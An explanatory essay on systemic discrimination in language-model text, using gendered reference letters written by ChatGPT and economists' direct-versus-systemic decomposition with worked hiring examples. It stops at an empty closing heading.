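# Systemic Discrimination in Text Generated by Language Models

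## Background: language models, social groups and two kinds of harm

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people use them to draft letters, summarize records, answer questions and screen job applicants. Systemic discrimination is a disparity between equally qualified people that arises because decisions made earlier or elsewhere shaped what a decision-maker sees. Language models can contribute to it if their text, taken together, puts a marginalized group at a disadvantage. A marginalized group has less power, status or opportunity than others in its society, whatever its size. The usual examples are women, racial minorities and speakers of low-status dialects.

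In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) took biographies drawn from Wikipedia, swapped names and pronouns to create male and female versions of the same career, and had ChatGPT write a reference letter from each version. The excerpts they print from the 6,028 letters contain no insults, but one woman is "great to work with", while the man with the identical career is "a standout in the industry". Wan and colleagues used a classifier to separate "agentic" sentences, which describe someone as leading or taking initiative, from "communal" ones about helping and getting along. Men's letters had a higher share of agentic sentences (t = 10.47). The difference is far too consistent to be chance, but too small to notice in a single letter. If the letters were split evenly by gender, it is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of the gap came from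 material that ChatGPT made up, since the sentences with no basis in the biography were even less agentic in women's letters than the rest.

Those were 2023 models, and later results are more mixed. Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, generated 1,400 letters with GPT-3.5 for common American names. Women's letters had more communal or doubt-raising words on four of six prompts, but the gaps in achievement and agentic language favoured men on some prompts and women on others. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, gave ChatGPT-5.0 thirty pairs of prompts about a would-be orthopaedic surgeon, named "Hannah" in one and "Eric" in the other. They found no significant difference in agentic, communal or achievement words. Hannah's letters did have more auxiliary verbs, communication words and personal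 pronouns. Mao and colleagues call these differences systematic, which seems too strong. With thirty comparisons, one or two should pass the usual significance threshold by chance, and all three differences disappeared when they renamed the applicant "Alex" (though a new one, in "prosocial" words, appeared). But with their sample they could reliably detect only gaps of about half a standard deviation or more, so they could easily have missed a gap the size of the 2023 one.

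### How models acquire associations with groups

Developers first train a model on a very large body of human writing, which is called pre-training. The model predicts the next word in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next word more probable. The model learns associations with social groups, such as women or Italians, from this writing without anyone teaching them explicitly. For example, if writers use "nurse" near "she" more often than near "he", a model must learn that pattern to predict their writing well.

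Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, watched this happen in small open models, using over 780 checkpoints, which are copies that developers save as training proceeds. Their tests consist of sentence pairs, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". A model leans towards stereotypes if it finds the stereotyped version more probable in more than half the pairs. To see where the leaning came from, they measured how closely the words sit together in the training text, using pointwise mutual information:

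PMI(u, v) = log [ p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v)) ]

Here p(u, v) is the probability that the two words occur together, and the value is above zero when they do so more often than chance would predict. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most steeply within the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was still learning the basics of language. The preference tended to be stronger on pairs where the training text leaned the same way, a correlation that was absent at the start of training and consistently positive from step 2,000. Changing the mix of training data had no consistent effect. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to balance but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests.

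A model can also exaggerate what it learned. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) compares biographies, professor reviews and reference letters written by people with those written by models. Both the human and model texts described men in more agentic terms than women, and the largest gaps were in the models' text.

Post-training follows pre-training and teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid unwanted content. Workers write or rank sample answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers the workers prefer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the workers' standpoints therefore influence the values trained into the model.

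Post-training undid very little of the earlier learning in the models that Yahia and colleagues tracked, and overall scores stayed roughly flat. But none of the models they followed into post-training had more than 13 billion parameters, and the test involved choosing between two ready-made sentences, which is a different task from writing a letter. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with value-oriented post-training looked unbiased on explicit tests but stereotyped more than their counterparts without it on word-association tasks. Sun and colleagues trace this to the models' early layers, which represented race less when the context was ambiguous. They guess that the safeguards then fail to switch on.

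Psychologists would call the hidden kind implicit bias, meaning automatic associations between groups and other concepts, which they measure in people through reaction times. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account from this literature in which such associations come from statistical regularities in a person's surroundings and don't require deep-seated prejudice. That account fits language models rather well. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found that gender, race and class shifted several models' internal representation of a user's expertise, even where the answers showed no gap. Artificially altering that representation changed the answers. The association therefore exists and could affect answers, though this doesn't establish that it does so in ordinary use. Early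 associations also don't determine which way a finished model will lean. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found that bias in hiring decisions reversed direction across model generations.

### How a model picks up a person's group

Users rarely state their race or gender, but what they write can hint at them. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) covers four kinds of cue: first names, dialect (the same request in Standard American English or African American Vernacular English), earlier conversation, and explicit labels. As the title suggests, researchers can reach different conclusions depending on which cue they use.

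Text can reveal a person's group even without the obvious cues. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) removed names and gendered words from real letters, then trained three models to guess the applicant's gender from the remaining wording. The best model was correct 68% of the time.

Ordinary conversations reveal much less about users. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to infer seven characteristics of users from single conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of them, gender and English proficiency. They also appended questions about salary, benefits, law, medicine and politics to real conversations and compared the advice of three smaller models. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups,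 the gap was at most $571, compared with as much as $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's group did. Since groups differ somewhat in what they talk about, topic is a partial proxy for group. If a model reacts to something that is more common in one group than in another, the groups can fare differently even when the model hasn't inferred who the user is.

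### Representational and allocative harm

Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocative harm occurs when a group gets less of a resource or opportunity, such as jobs, loans or care. Representational harm occurs when a portrayal stereotypes, demeans or oversimplifies a group, or leaves it out. The distinction comes from a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, and *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) credits the four with introducing allocative harm to machine learning. Crawford also presented the distinction in a 2017 keynote at the field's main conference. She said representational harm can happen "regardless of whether resources are being withheld", as quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*.

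Papers differ on what makes a portrayal harmful when nobody loses a job over it. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) describes outputs that affect what people believe and feel about a group, and therefore the group's standing in society. Experiments can test for this effect. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, go further and define the harm as the entrenchment of a social hierarchy. On their account, the harm occurs when a system reproduces the hierarchy in its output, whether or not a reader's mind changes later. Their definition includes flattering stereotypes, such as the "model minority" image of Asian Americans. Anyone who first wants evidence that someone was injured will object that this settles by definition much of what an experiment might have tested. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point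 of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, argues on moral grounds for keeping the two kinds of harm apart, because an unequal distribution of goods doesn't explain what is wrong with ranking some people as inferior to others.

Representational harm can also lead to allocative harm. In her keynote, Crawford gave the example of a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up applicants may see these advertisements and reject Black applicants. Reference letters could have a similar effect, since they portray a candidate to a selection committee. According to earlier research that Wan and colleagues review, readers generally take agentic language as a sign that someone is worth hiring.

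Researchers have assumed this link more often than they have measured it. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocative harm as a motive, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The link can also fail. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) tested ten models on two allocation tasks and found that common bias metrics did not reliably capture the disparities in who received what. When places are limited, only those above the cut-off are selected, and a difference in average scores may not show who they are.

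### Individual and institutional discrimination

The idea that a group can suffer discrimination without an identifiable discriminator is much older than language models. In *Black Power* (1967), the activist Stokely Carmichael and the political scientist Charles V. Hamilton separated individual from institutional racism. When white terrorists bombed a church in Birmingham, Alabama, and killed four Black girls, that was individual racism, and most of society deplored it. In the same city, they wrote, five hundred Black babies died every year because they lacked proper food, shelter and medical care. They called this institutional racism, and it drew far less condemnation because it arose from the normal operation of respected institutions. The concept remains contested, partly because people disagree about whether to call an outcome racist when it can occur without anyone involved being racist.

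American law reached a related distinction four years later, in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, had restricted Black workers at a North Carolina plant to the labor department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. The company dropped that rule when the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, but it required a high-school diploma for the better jobs and began requiring passing scores on two aptitude tests as well. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers. It held that Congress had also forbidden practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that the company could not show that its requirements were related to job performance. Lawyers now distinguish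 disparate treatment, which is intentional unequal treatment, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice burdens one group more without sufficient justification.

The letters fit neither category neatly. Disparate treatment is an awkward label because ChatGPT has no intentions of the sort that courts look for in an employer. But a process that gives Kelly and Joseph different letters for the same career isn't a neutral practice like a diploma requirement either. The committee may apply a single fair standard to every letter and still choose fewer women, because the letters already describe women and men differently. There is also no single rule for a court to strike down, as there was at Duke Power, because the letters come from thousands of writers and each letter is unobjectionable on its own.

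### The question and the main views

On the structural view, text can be part of a discriminatory system even when no single output is a discriminatory act, and generated text should be judged by what it adds to existing inequality between groups. On the equal-treatment view, a model discriminates when it treats similar people differently. If Kelly gets a weaker letter than Joseph, Kelly has a complaint, and Joseph would have the same complaint if his letter were weaker. On the accuracy view, a model should report what is true or produce what the user asked for, and adjusting its outputs to even out groups distorts them.

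## How systemic discrimination is told apart from individual discrimination

An employer who judges Kelly's and Joseph's letters by the same standard may still pick Joseph, because ChatGPT wrote him the stronger letter. In *Systemic Discrimination* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025), Bohren, Hull and Imas treat a career as a network of decisions, each of which can change what other decision-makers see. They measure how much of a gap between groups arises at the decision being studied, such as the employer's choice, and how much arises elsewhere, such as when the letter was written.

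### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

Most economic research in this area concerns direct discrimination, which means treating people differently because of their group when everything else the decision-maker sees is the same. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) describes the two standard explanations for it. In taste-based discrimination, an employer dislikes hiring members of a group. In statistical discrimination, the employer has no such dislike but treats group membership as a clue to how productive someone will be. Both explanations assume that the employer uses group membership to decide, so neither covers an employer who ignores gender but relies on recommendation letters that favour men.

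A draft of Bohren, Hull and Imas's *Systemic Discrimination* (2024) gives the formal definitions. A decision-maker sees a person's group and a signal, which is everything else in the file, and applies a rule to both to reach a decision. Direct discrimination occurs when the rule gives different results for people from different groups with the same signal. Total discrimination is the difference in average outcome between equally qualified members of two groups. Systemic discrimination is the difference that would remain if the decision-maker applied one group's rule to everyone, because equally qualified people from the two groups would still have different signals.

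Here is an example with made-up numbers. A group of men and a group of women are equally able. A language model writes strong letters for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Employers pay no attention to gender, and they hire 50% of applicants with strong letters and 10% of those with weak ones. The hiring rates are then:

Men: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

Women: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%

The gap between men's and women's chances is 8 points. All of it is systemic, since a man and a woman with the same letter have the same chance. It is smaller than the 20-point gap in letters because a strong letter raises an applicant's chances by only 40 points, and 40% of 20 is 8. If employers ignored letters, the gap in chances would be zero however biased the model was. Bohren and colleagues call this link between the earlier decision and the later one the interaction component, the part researchers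 most often leave unmeasured.

Now suppose that employers favour women slightly, and hire 53% of women with strong letters and 13% of women with weak ones. There are four combinations of letters and hiring rule:

| | Men's letters | Women's letters |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that employers apply to men | 34% | 26% |
| Rule that employers apply to women | 37% | 29% |

Only two of the four cells describe what actually happens. Men get 34% and women get 29%, a gap of 5 points in men's favour. The other two cells are hypothetical, and they let us split the gap into parts. In the right-hand column, switching from the men's rule to the women's raises women's chances by 3 points, so direct discrimination is −3 (counting a gap in men's favour as positive). In the top row, switching from men's letters to women's lowers the chances by 8 points, so systemic discrimination is +8.

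In symbols, write μ(r, g) for the average outcome when employers apply the rule for group r to the files of group g, with m for men and f for women, all at the same level of qualification. Then:

Total = μ(m, m) − μ(f, f)

Direct = μ(m, f) − μ(f, f)

Systemic = μ(m, m) − μ(m, f)

Total = Direct + Systemic

One could also go through the bottom-left cell, changing the rule first and the letters second. In this table, the result is the same. But suppose employers give women a bonus only for strong letters, and hire 57.5% of women with strong letters. Women's overall rate is still 29% and the total is still 5. The direct part, however, is −3 if we measure it on women's letters and −4.5 if we measure it on men's, because more men have strong letters. The systemic part is then 8 or 9.5. Bohren and colleagues give both versions and their average. The total doesn't depend on which version is used,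 but the share of the gap that is "systemic" can, so anyone quoting that share has chosen a version.

### What a paired audit measures

A paired audit changes only a sign of group membership, such as the name on a résumé, and compares the decisions. Because the researcher assigns the names at random, nothing else in the file can explain a difference. This makes the audit a very good test for direct discrimination at the decision being audited. But holding the rest of the file fixed also leaves out of the comparison any disadvantage that is already in the file.

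In the first version of the example, a paired audit of employers would find no bias, although women lose 8 points. In the second, it would find a 3-point bias against men, although women remain 5 points behind. To detect the 8-point loss, an auditor has to audit the letter writer. Wan and colleagues did this by swapping names on identical careers. They found direct discrimination by ChatGPT, and the same difference in wording becomes systemic discrimination once an employer relies on the letters.

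The audit's result is still correct. A man with a strong letter has a 50% chance, while a woman with the same letter has a 53% chance, and on the equal-treatment view he has a complaint whatever the letter writer did to her. A clean audit also doesn't imply that there is a hidden disadvantage. If the model wrote strong letters for equal shares of men and women, the letters would create no such disadvantage.

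If discrimination affected applicants' credit scores, comparing people with equal scores hides some of that discrimination. Economists call this the "bad control" problem. Chicago Booth, the business school where Imas works, reports a similar criticism from outside economics. In response to studies that controlled for applicants' credit scores and debts before looking for racial bias, the journalist Michael Hobbes joked that racism disappears once you remove the influence of every other racist system. Researchers who control for nothing make the opposite mistake and count every difference between groups as discrimination, including differences that have another cause.

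An older version of the economists' paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas's *Systemic Discrimination* (2022), reports an online experiment in which the reversal occurred. A hundred workers counted zeroes in tables of digits, and the researchers randomly assigned them to group a or group b. Another 300 participants, the recommenders, estimated how many tables each worker had solved. They based their estimates on a score that the researchers had shifted up by one point on average for group a and down by one for group b. The recommenders knew about the shift and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Recommenders who couldn't see a worker's group rated group b 0.85 points lower than equally productive members of group a. Those who could see it favoured group b among workers with the same score, but still rated group b 0.46 points lower at equal productivity.

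Anyone who compared workers with equal scores would have concluded that the informed recommenders discriminated against group a. Bohren and colleagues call that conclusion misleading because the recommenders had only partly undone a disadvantage that group b started with. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. One of the paper's estimates of the tilt towards group b is 0.66 points and another is 0.07, though the two should in principle be close because both average the same comparison over the same scores.

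A third set of participants did not make this correction. They saw only the ratings from recommenders who had not known the workers' groups. Some of these participants knew each worker's group and could have adjusted for the bias, yet they rated group b 1.04 points lower, about the same as participants who did not know the groups (0.95). Bohren and colleagues suggest that they wrongly assumed the recommenders had already corrected the scores. An employer could easily make the same assumption about a letter written by a chatbot.

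### Who counts as equally qualified

Total discrimination is a gap between equally qualified people, so its size depends on what "equally qualified" means. Onuchic likewise describes discrimination in general as differential treatment of "ostensibly" equal people, and says a researcher has to specify in what respect they are equal. Bohren and colleagues call the chosen standard the reference qualification.

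An invented case about cancer screening illustrates the difference. A nurse takes a patient's history and passes a file to a doctor, who decides whether to recommend screening. One economist gives the doctor identical files for white and Black patients and finds that the doctor recommends screening slightly less often for the white patients. A second has patients tell the nurse identical histories and finds that white patients get slightly more recommendations, because the nurse records their histories in more serious language. A third compares patients with the same actual cancer status and finds that white patients get far more recommendations. This is because Black patients are less likely to know their family history, since their parents and grandparents had less contact with doctors.

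All three calculated correctly, but they disagree because the first counts patients as equal if their files match, the second if they said the same things, and the third if they are equally ill. The doctor in this story appears to know about the nurse's bias and partly corrects for it.

For Kelly and Joseph, the possible standards run from narrow to wide:

- If they are equal only when their whole files match, letters included, then any discrimination is direct discrimination by the employer.
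- If they are equal when their résumés matched before anyone wrote a letter, the total includes what the letter writer did.
- If they are equal when they could do the job equally well, it also includes any earlier bias that made one résumé look worse than it should.
- If everyone counts as equal from the start, the entire gap between men and women is discrimination, including the part due to differences in skill.

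The third standard is close to the one in *Griggs*, where the question was whether a worker could do the job, not whether they held a diploma. Bohren and colleagues connect it with disparate impact in general. The second standard is usually the most useful for judging a model's letters because it isolates what the model added and doesn't require anyone to measure ability, which is hard. Its drawback is that it takes the résumé as given. If a biased manager denied Kelly a promotion, a model that accurately reports her lower rank adds nothing to the measured gap.

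Researchers can't use statistics to choose among these standards. Bohren and colleagues mention an open dispute about preferences. If social expectations lead women to choose jobs with flexible hours, a researcher can include that choice in the system and count its effects as systemic discrimination, or leave it out. The accuracy view and the structural view will often differ on this point. Someone who thinks a résumé is simply a fact to report will start the comparison after it, while someone concerned with how the résumé came about will start earlier.

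### The experiments with hiring managers

The economists developed a method they call an iterated audit to measure direct and systemic discrimination separately. It uses three sets of applications. Set A has the advantaged group's names and files. Set B has the same files under the disadvantaged group's names. Set C has the disadvantaged group's names and the files its members would have after earlier discrimination. Comparing A with B gives direct discrimination, B with C gives systemic discrimination, and A with C gives the total. In the table above, the figures are 34% for A, 37% for B and 29% for C.

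The 2022 version, revised in December 2023, applies this to race and work experience. It builds on a 2003 study by the sociologist Devah Pager, in which employers advanced 34% of white applicants for entry-level jobs but only 14% of equally qualified Black applicants. The economists therefore added a line of entry-level experience to two of the six résumés in sets A and B and to one of the six in set C. They asked 208 hiring managers to rate from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to hire each applicant. The managers had a reason to answer honestly, because their ratings determined which real job seekers the researchers would show them. The managers also knew Pager's results, including the gap between white and Black applicants.

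The total gap was 0.46 points, or about 20% of a standard deviation. Direct discrimination accounted for a statistically insignificant 0.08 points, which left 0.39 points as systemic. So the managers passed on the effects of the earlier discrimination even though they knew about it.

The split between direct and systemic discrimination is less certain than the total, however. The standard error on the direct part is 0.21 points, so the data are compatible with no direct discrimination and also with a direct gap as large as the whole total. The systemic part is significant only at the 10% level, and it is suspiciously large given how few résumés changed. If only one résumé in six lost its line of experience, the loss must have lowered the score by about 2.3 points on a 10-point scale, nearly a full standard deviation, to produce an average difference of 0.39.

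It is also unclear whether the managers made a mistake. Bohren and colleagues suspect outcome bias, a tendency to credit people for results that depend largely on luck or other people's decisions. But a manager who believes that experience makes someone better at the job could reasonably prefer experienced applicants, even knowing that discrimination had kept others from gaining experience. The economists acknowledge that this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

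The published paper has two experiments, and one is very close to the example of Kelly and Joseph. According to the 2024 draft, the researchers gave a language model identical résumés for STEM jobs, under male and female names, and had it write reference letters. They then recruited 296 hiring managers, who each rated four candidates on their chances of reaching the next stage and on the hourly wage they would expect. Set A had men's names and letters written for men. Set B had the letters from Set A with female names and pronouns, and Set C had women's names and letters written for women.

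Candidates in set A scored higher than those in set C by 28.6% of a standard deviation on hiring and 31.4% of a standard deviation on wages, and their expected wage in money was 21% higher. When the letter was the same, the gap between men and women was small and not statistically significant. The letters alone accounted for 26.6% of a standard deviation on hiring and 42.7% on wages. Since the direct and systemic parts add up to the total, the managers must have favoured women on wages by about 11% of a standard deviation when the letters matched. That could be due to chance, but the pattern is the same as in the constructed example, with a direct part in women's favour and a larger systemic part against them.

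This is much stronger evidence than the résumé experiment that model-written text can affect decisions, because everything in the file except the letter stayed the same. But the economists' regressions cluster standard errors by manager, which accounts for chance in who did the rating but not in which letters the model wrote. The result may therefore generalize more reliably to other managers than to other letters, including those from newer models.

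The other published experiment measures how discrimination builds up over two rounds of hiring. The researchers sent fictitious applications to entry-level sales jobs at American automotive companies. Among applicants without experience, 25.6% of those with distinctively white names got a callback, compared with 13.2% of those with distinctively Black names. For applicants with one previous job, the figures were 31% and 27%. An audit of experienced applicants alone would find a gap of 4 points, but many Black applicants would never have got the first job and would compete in the second round without experience.

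To estimate what this adds, the economists combined the callback rates with the number of local vacancies and hiring managers' estimates of how often a callback leads to an offer. In a town with the median number of openings (eight), total discrimination in the second round was nearly double the direct part. The systemic share was smaller in towns with very few openings, where experience made little difference, and in towns with many, where nearly everybody could eventually find a first job. The callback gaps come from real employers, but the career effects are calculated, because the applicants were fictitious and never held a first job.

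### Informational and technological sources

Bohren and colleagues distinguish two ways earlier discrimination can produce a later gap. It can make equally productive people look different, which they call an informational source, or it can make people differ in productivity, which they call a technological source (the term does not refer to computers).

Kelly's weaker letter is an informational source of systemic discrimination. She can do the job as well as Joseph, but the employer gets a worse signal about her. This is called signal inflation, which means that one group's signals are better on average at the same level of productivity. An employer who knew the size of the bias could correct for it by reading women's letters more generously. In a paired audit, that correction would look like discrimination against men, even if it made the final decisions more accurate.

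Letters can also differ in how much information they contain. If a model gave men specific praise and women general pleasantries, employers would learn less about the women. Reading every woman's letter more generously wouldn't show employers which women were best; they would need better information. In the 2024 draft, Bohren and colleagues test this mechanism, which they call differential screening, with 501 participants playing hiring managers. A manager saw a worker's test score only if a recruiter had picked that worker earlier, and recruiters picked 64% of the men but 36% of the women. Among workers with high scores, the missing information lowered women's hiring rate by 9 percentage points. Among those with low scores, it seemed to raise women's rate by 4 points, although that estimate is not significant on its own. Vague letters would presumably hurt the strongest women most, since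 they would gain the most from employers knowing how good they are.

Systemic discrimination with a technological source arises without the employer misreading anything, as another experiment in the 2022 version shows. Participants chose how many tasks to complete, knowing that two companies would pay them according to a noisy measure of their output. Company 1 added to the measure for one group and subtracted from it for the other, while Company 2 treated everyone alike. Participants in the disfavoured group chose to do fewer tasks, and as a result they also earned 20% less from Company 2.

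Advice could have a similar effect. Bohren and colleagues cite evidence that women receive more career advice about work-life balance than men do, which could discourage them from training for the most competitive fields. If a chatbot gave women such advice more often, some of them would actually be less qualified for those fields by the time they applied. Correcting their letters would not close that gap. Someone would have to change the advice or help people acquire the skills later.

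### Three things people call systemic

The economists' use of "systemic" is one of several, so two people can both call a language model systemically biased but mean different things, which require different evidence.

Some researchers call discrimination "systemic" when one actor discriminates repeatedly. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters use the word this way in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, for which they sent repeated applications to the same large companies to find out which ones were biased. Repetition matters because a single rejection could have many causes, but a company that keeps favouring white names across hundreds of vacancies probably has a pattern of discrimination. Bohren and colleagues object to the label and would call this institutional direct discrimination. A paired audit is the right tool for detecting it, provided that it tests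 the same actor often enough. Language models are unusually easy to test in this way because a researcher can put the same request to a model thousands of times.

Lawyers are more likely to use "systemic discrimination" to mean a neutral practice with unequal effects, as in *Griggs*. A firm that rejected every application containing nonstandard grammar, for example, would pass a paired audit that changed only names, because its rule ignores names. Showing a problem would require rejection rates for different groups among people who could do the job, and evidence about whether the job requires standard grammar. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes the regulation of discrimination as fundamentally a problem of attribution, in which the source of a disparity is often very hard to find but determines whether the law offers a remedy and which one.

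Sociologists often understand systemic discrimination more broadly, as a structure that keeps a group behind even when no particular actor in that structure is discriminating now. Onuchic quotes the sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager, who describe the common idea behind several related terms as "something other than individuals may discriminate by race". *Towards a Conception of Systemic Discrimination* (2026), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that philosophers and legal institutions lack a robust conception of systemic discrimination, partly because most countries' laws target individual acts and perpetrators.

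A claim that a structure discriminates needs evidence for each step in the process. For the letters, the evidence must show that the writer describes equally qualified men and women differently, that readers respond to the difference, and that nobody later in the process cancels it out. A gap in final outcomes could have arisen elsewhere, and employers might ignore a gap in the letters, so neither gap is enough on its own. The iterated audit tests the first two steps by experiment, for the letters and managers in the study.

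The economists' definition doesn't quite cover the sociologists' idea, because it requires direct discrimination at some other point in the system. In Kelly's case, that happened when the model wrote a different letter because of her name. But suppose a model writes vaguely about careers in which mostly women work, because its training text contains little about those careers. It would give a man in the same career an equally vague letter. Women would be disadvantaged more often, yet neither the letter writer nor the employer would have treated a woman differently from a man. Bohren and colleagues can include some of these cases by treating the design of the signal as a choice by the dominant group. This works for an aptitude test that somebody designed around white applicants, but it is harder to apply to a gap in what millions of people happened to write about.

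### Where the framework fits text poorly

A hiring decision has an applicant, a decider and an outcome that is better or worse for the applicant. Much generated text has none of these. If a model writes a story in which the Italian is lazy, nobody has been turned down, and no equally qualified non-Italian got a better result. The framework can include the story only as an influence on some later decision, such as a landlord's choice of tenant. This is a minor limitation if representational harm matters only through its consequences. But under the definition that Corvi and colleagues give, the portrayal is itself the harm, and data on landlords' decisions would not measure it.

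Even where there is a decision, text is harder to study than a résumé entry. A previous job is either listed or not, so a researcher can work out what it is worth to an employer, but a letter can vary in countless ways. In their letter experiment, Bohren and colleagues controlled for standard measures of language about ability, leadership, standing out and agency, and this barely reduced women's disadvantage. The estimates for the individual measures are very imprecise, so agentic wording may still matter, but word counts are a poor substitute for showing the letters to employers. Mao and colleagues found no significant difference in agentic words for a newer ChatGPT, but employers could still have preferred one set of letters.

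It is also hard to define what it means to change the group while keeping the text the same. In set B of the letter experiment, the researchers switched the names and pronouns in letters written for men, but some of the remaining wording may still have suggested a man. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* found that removing subtler cues as well reduced accuracy in guessing an applicant's gender by at most 5.5%, and accuracy stayed better than chance. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Batista and Chintalapudi, 2026) tested language models as recruiters, varying gendered wording separately from the name and pronouns, and found that the wording had the more consistent effect. An audit that swaps only names would miss that effect. With dialect, the group and the text can't be separated at all, because the way a person writes is both a sign of their group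 and part of what the reader is judging.

Finally, Bohren and colleagues leave out interactions between applicants to keep their model simple. That is reasonable for measuring how a manager responds to one file. But if most applicants use the same chatbot, strong letters will become more common, and employers may give letters less weight or look for other signs of quality. In the constructed example, the 40-point advantage of a strong letter would then shrink, and so would the 8-point gap, even though the chatbot was as biased as before.

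## The structural view: generated text can reinforce an unjust order

Suppose a model writes thousands of stories in which most of the women are mothers and most of the men are generals. Nobody has lost a job, and no reader could point to an offensive sentence. People who hold the structural view think that the model may still have wronged women. They rarely set out their argument step by step, but it has four premises:

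1. Society ranks social groups. Some groups have more power, status and opportunity than others, and nothing about their members justifies this.
2. Language helps to maintain the ranking, because it spreads beliefs about which groups are competent, normal or worth listening to.
3. Language models learn from this language and reproduce it on a very large scale.
4. Helping to maintain an unjust ranking can wrong the people at the bottom of it, even if nobody intends it and each contribution is harmless on its own.

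It follows that a model's output can wrong a group even if no one intends it and no single sentence is offensive. Showing that a particular model does this requires further evidence that its text favors the same groups as the unjust social ranking and that such text helps keep the ranking in place.

### How the argument developed

The claim about language comes from sociolinguistics and is much older than language models. Blodgett and colleagues brought it into computer science in 2020. People use labels to sort others into groups, and the labels carry beliefs about what the groups are like. Beliefs about how people talk also turn into beliefs about the people. African-American English, for example, is a rule-governed dialect, but many Americans hear it as bad English. This puts its speakers at a disadvantage at school, when they look for housing, and in court, where listeners may misunderstand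 or disbelieve their testimony.

Software that detects toxic language tends to score tweets in this dialect as more offensive than other tweets. Blodgett and colleagues think the software renews an old stigma, in addition to being inaccurate. Platforms may remove more of these tweets, leaving speakers less space to use their dialect, or speakers may change how they write to avoid removal.

Only 17 of the 146 papers in their survey dealt with language modelling or dialogue, so the argument was not originally about chatbots. They also urged researchers to treat representational harms as "harmful in their own right", arguing that language maintains social hierarchies. This reason is slightly odd because it seems to be about consequences. If a stereotype is bad because it keeps a group down, a stereotype that kept nobody down would be harmless. The advice makes more sense if low standing is itself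 an injury, whether or not anyone later loses a job because of it. Kong defends this idea as relational equality, the ideal of a society whose members relate to each other as equals.

The case that models reproduce the dominant groups' language comes mainly from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In 2016, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. For its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a much larger collection of web pages and kept those most similar to GPT-2's training text. The makers of another dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This removed pornography, but it would also have removed pages that LGBTQ people wrote for each other.

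Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in English training text than in the population. Their figures describe who writes online, not what those people believe, so they don't quite show this. They do show that some groups had far more influence on the training text than others.

Bender and colleagues also describe how biased output could cause harm. When people publish biased text that a model wrote, readers from the stereotyped group may feel belittled, or do worse at a task because they fear confirming the stereotype. Other readers may absorb the stereotype and later discriminate, perhaps without noticing. Developers then train new models on the published text, and the cycle repeats. Another risk is "value-lock", in which a model keeps using wording that a social movement has since persuaded people to drop. Bender and colleagues doubted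 that even large companies could afford to retrain models often enough to prevent this. Developers now release new models several times a year, so this worry has weakened, although old text still makes up much of the training data.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, explained most clearly how text can stereotype without an offensive sentence. They distinguish "pointwise" stereotyping, which is visible in a single output, from "distributional" stereotyping, which is a pattern across many outputs that each look harmless. One of their examples is a model that writes fantasy stories with male villains but never female ones. If villains were equally likely to be men or women, the chance of ten male villains in a row would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Someone who reads ten such stories therefore has quite a lot of evidence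 of bias, even though no single story provides any.

Weidinger and colleagues also describe how a majority view can crowd out other views. For example, a model might define a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children. If 60% of the relevant training text describes families this way, a model that always chooses the most likely continuation will produce that definition every time. Chatbots usually choose with some randomness, which reduces the effect.

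### Injustice without a culprit

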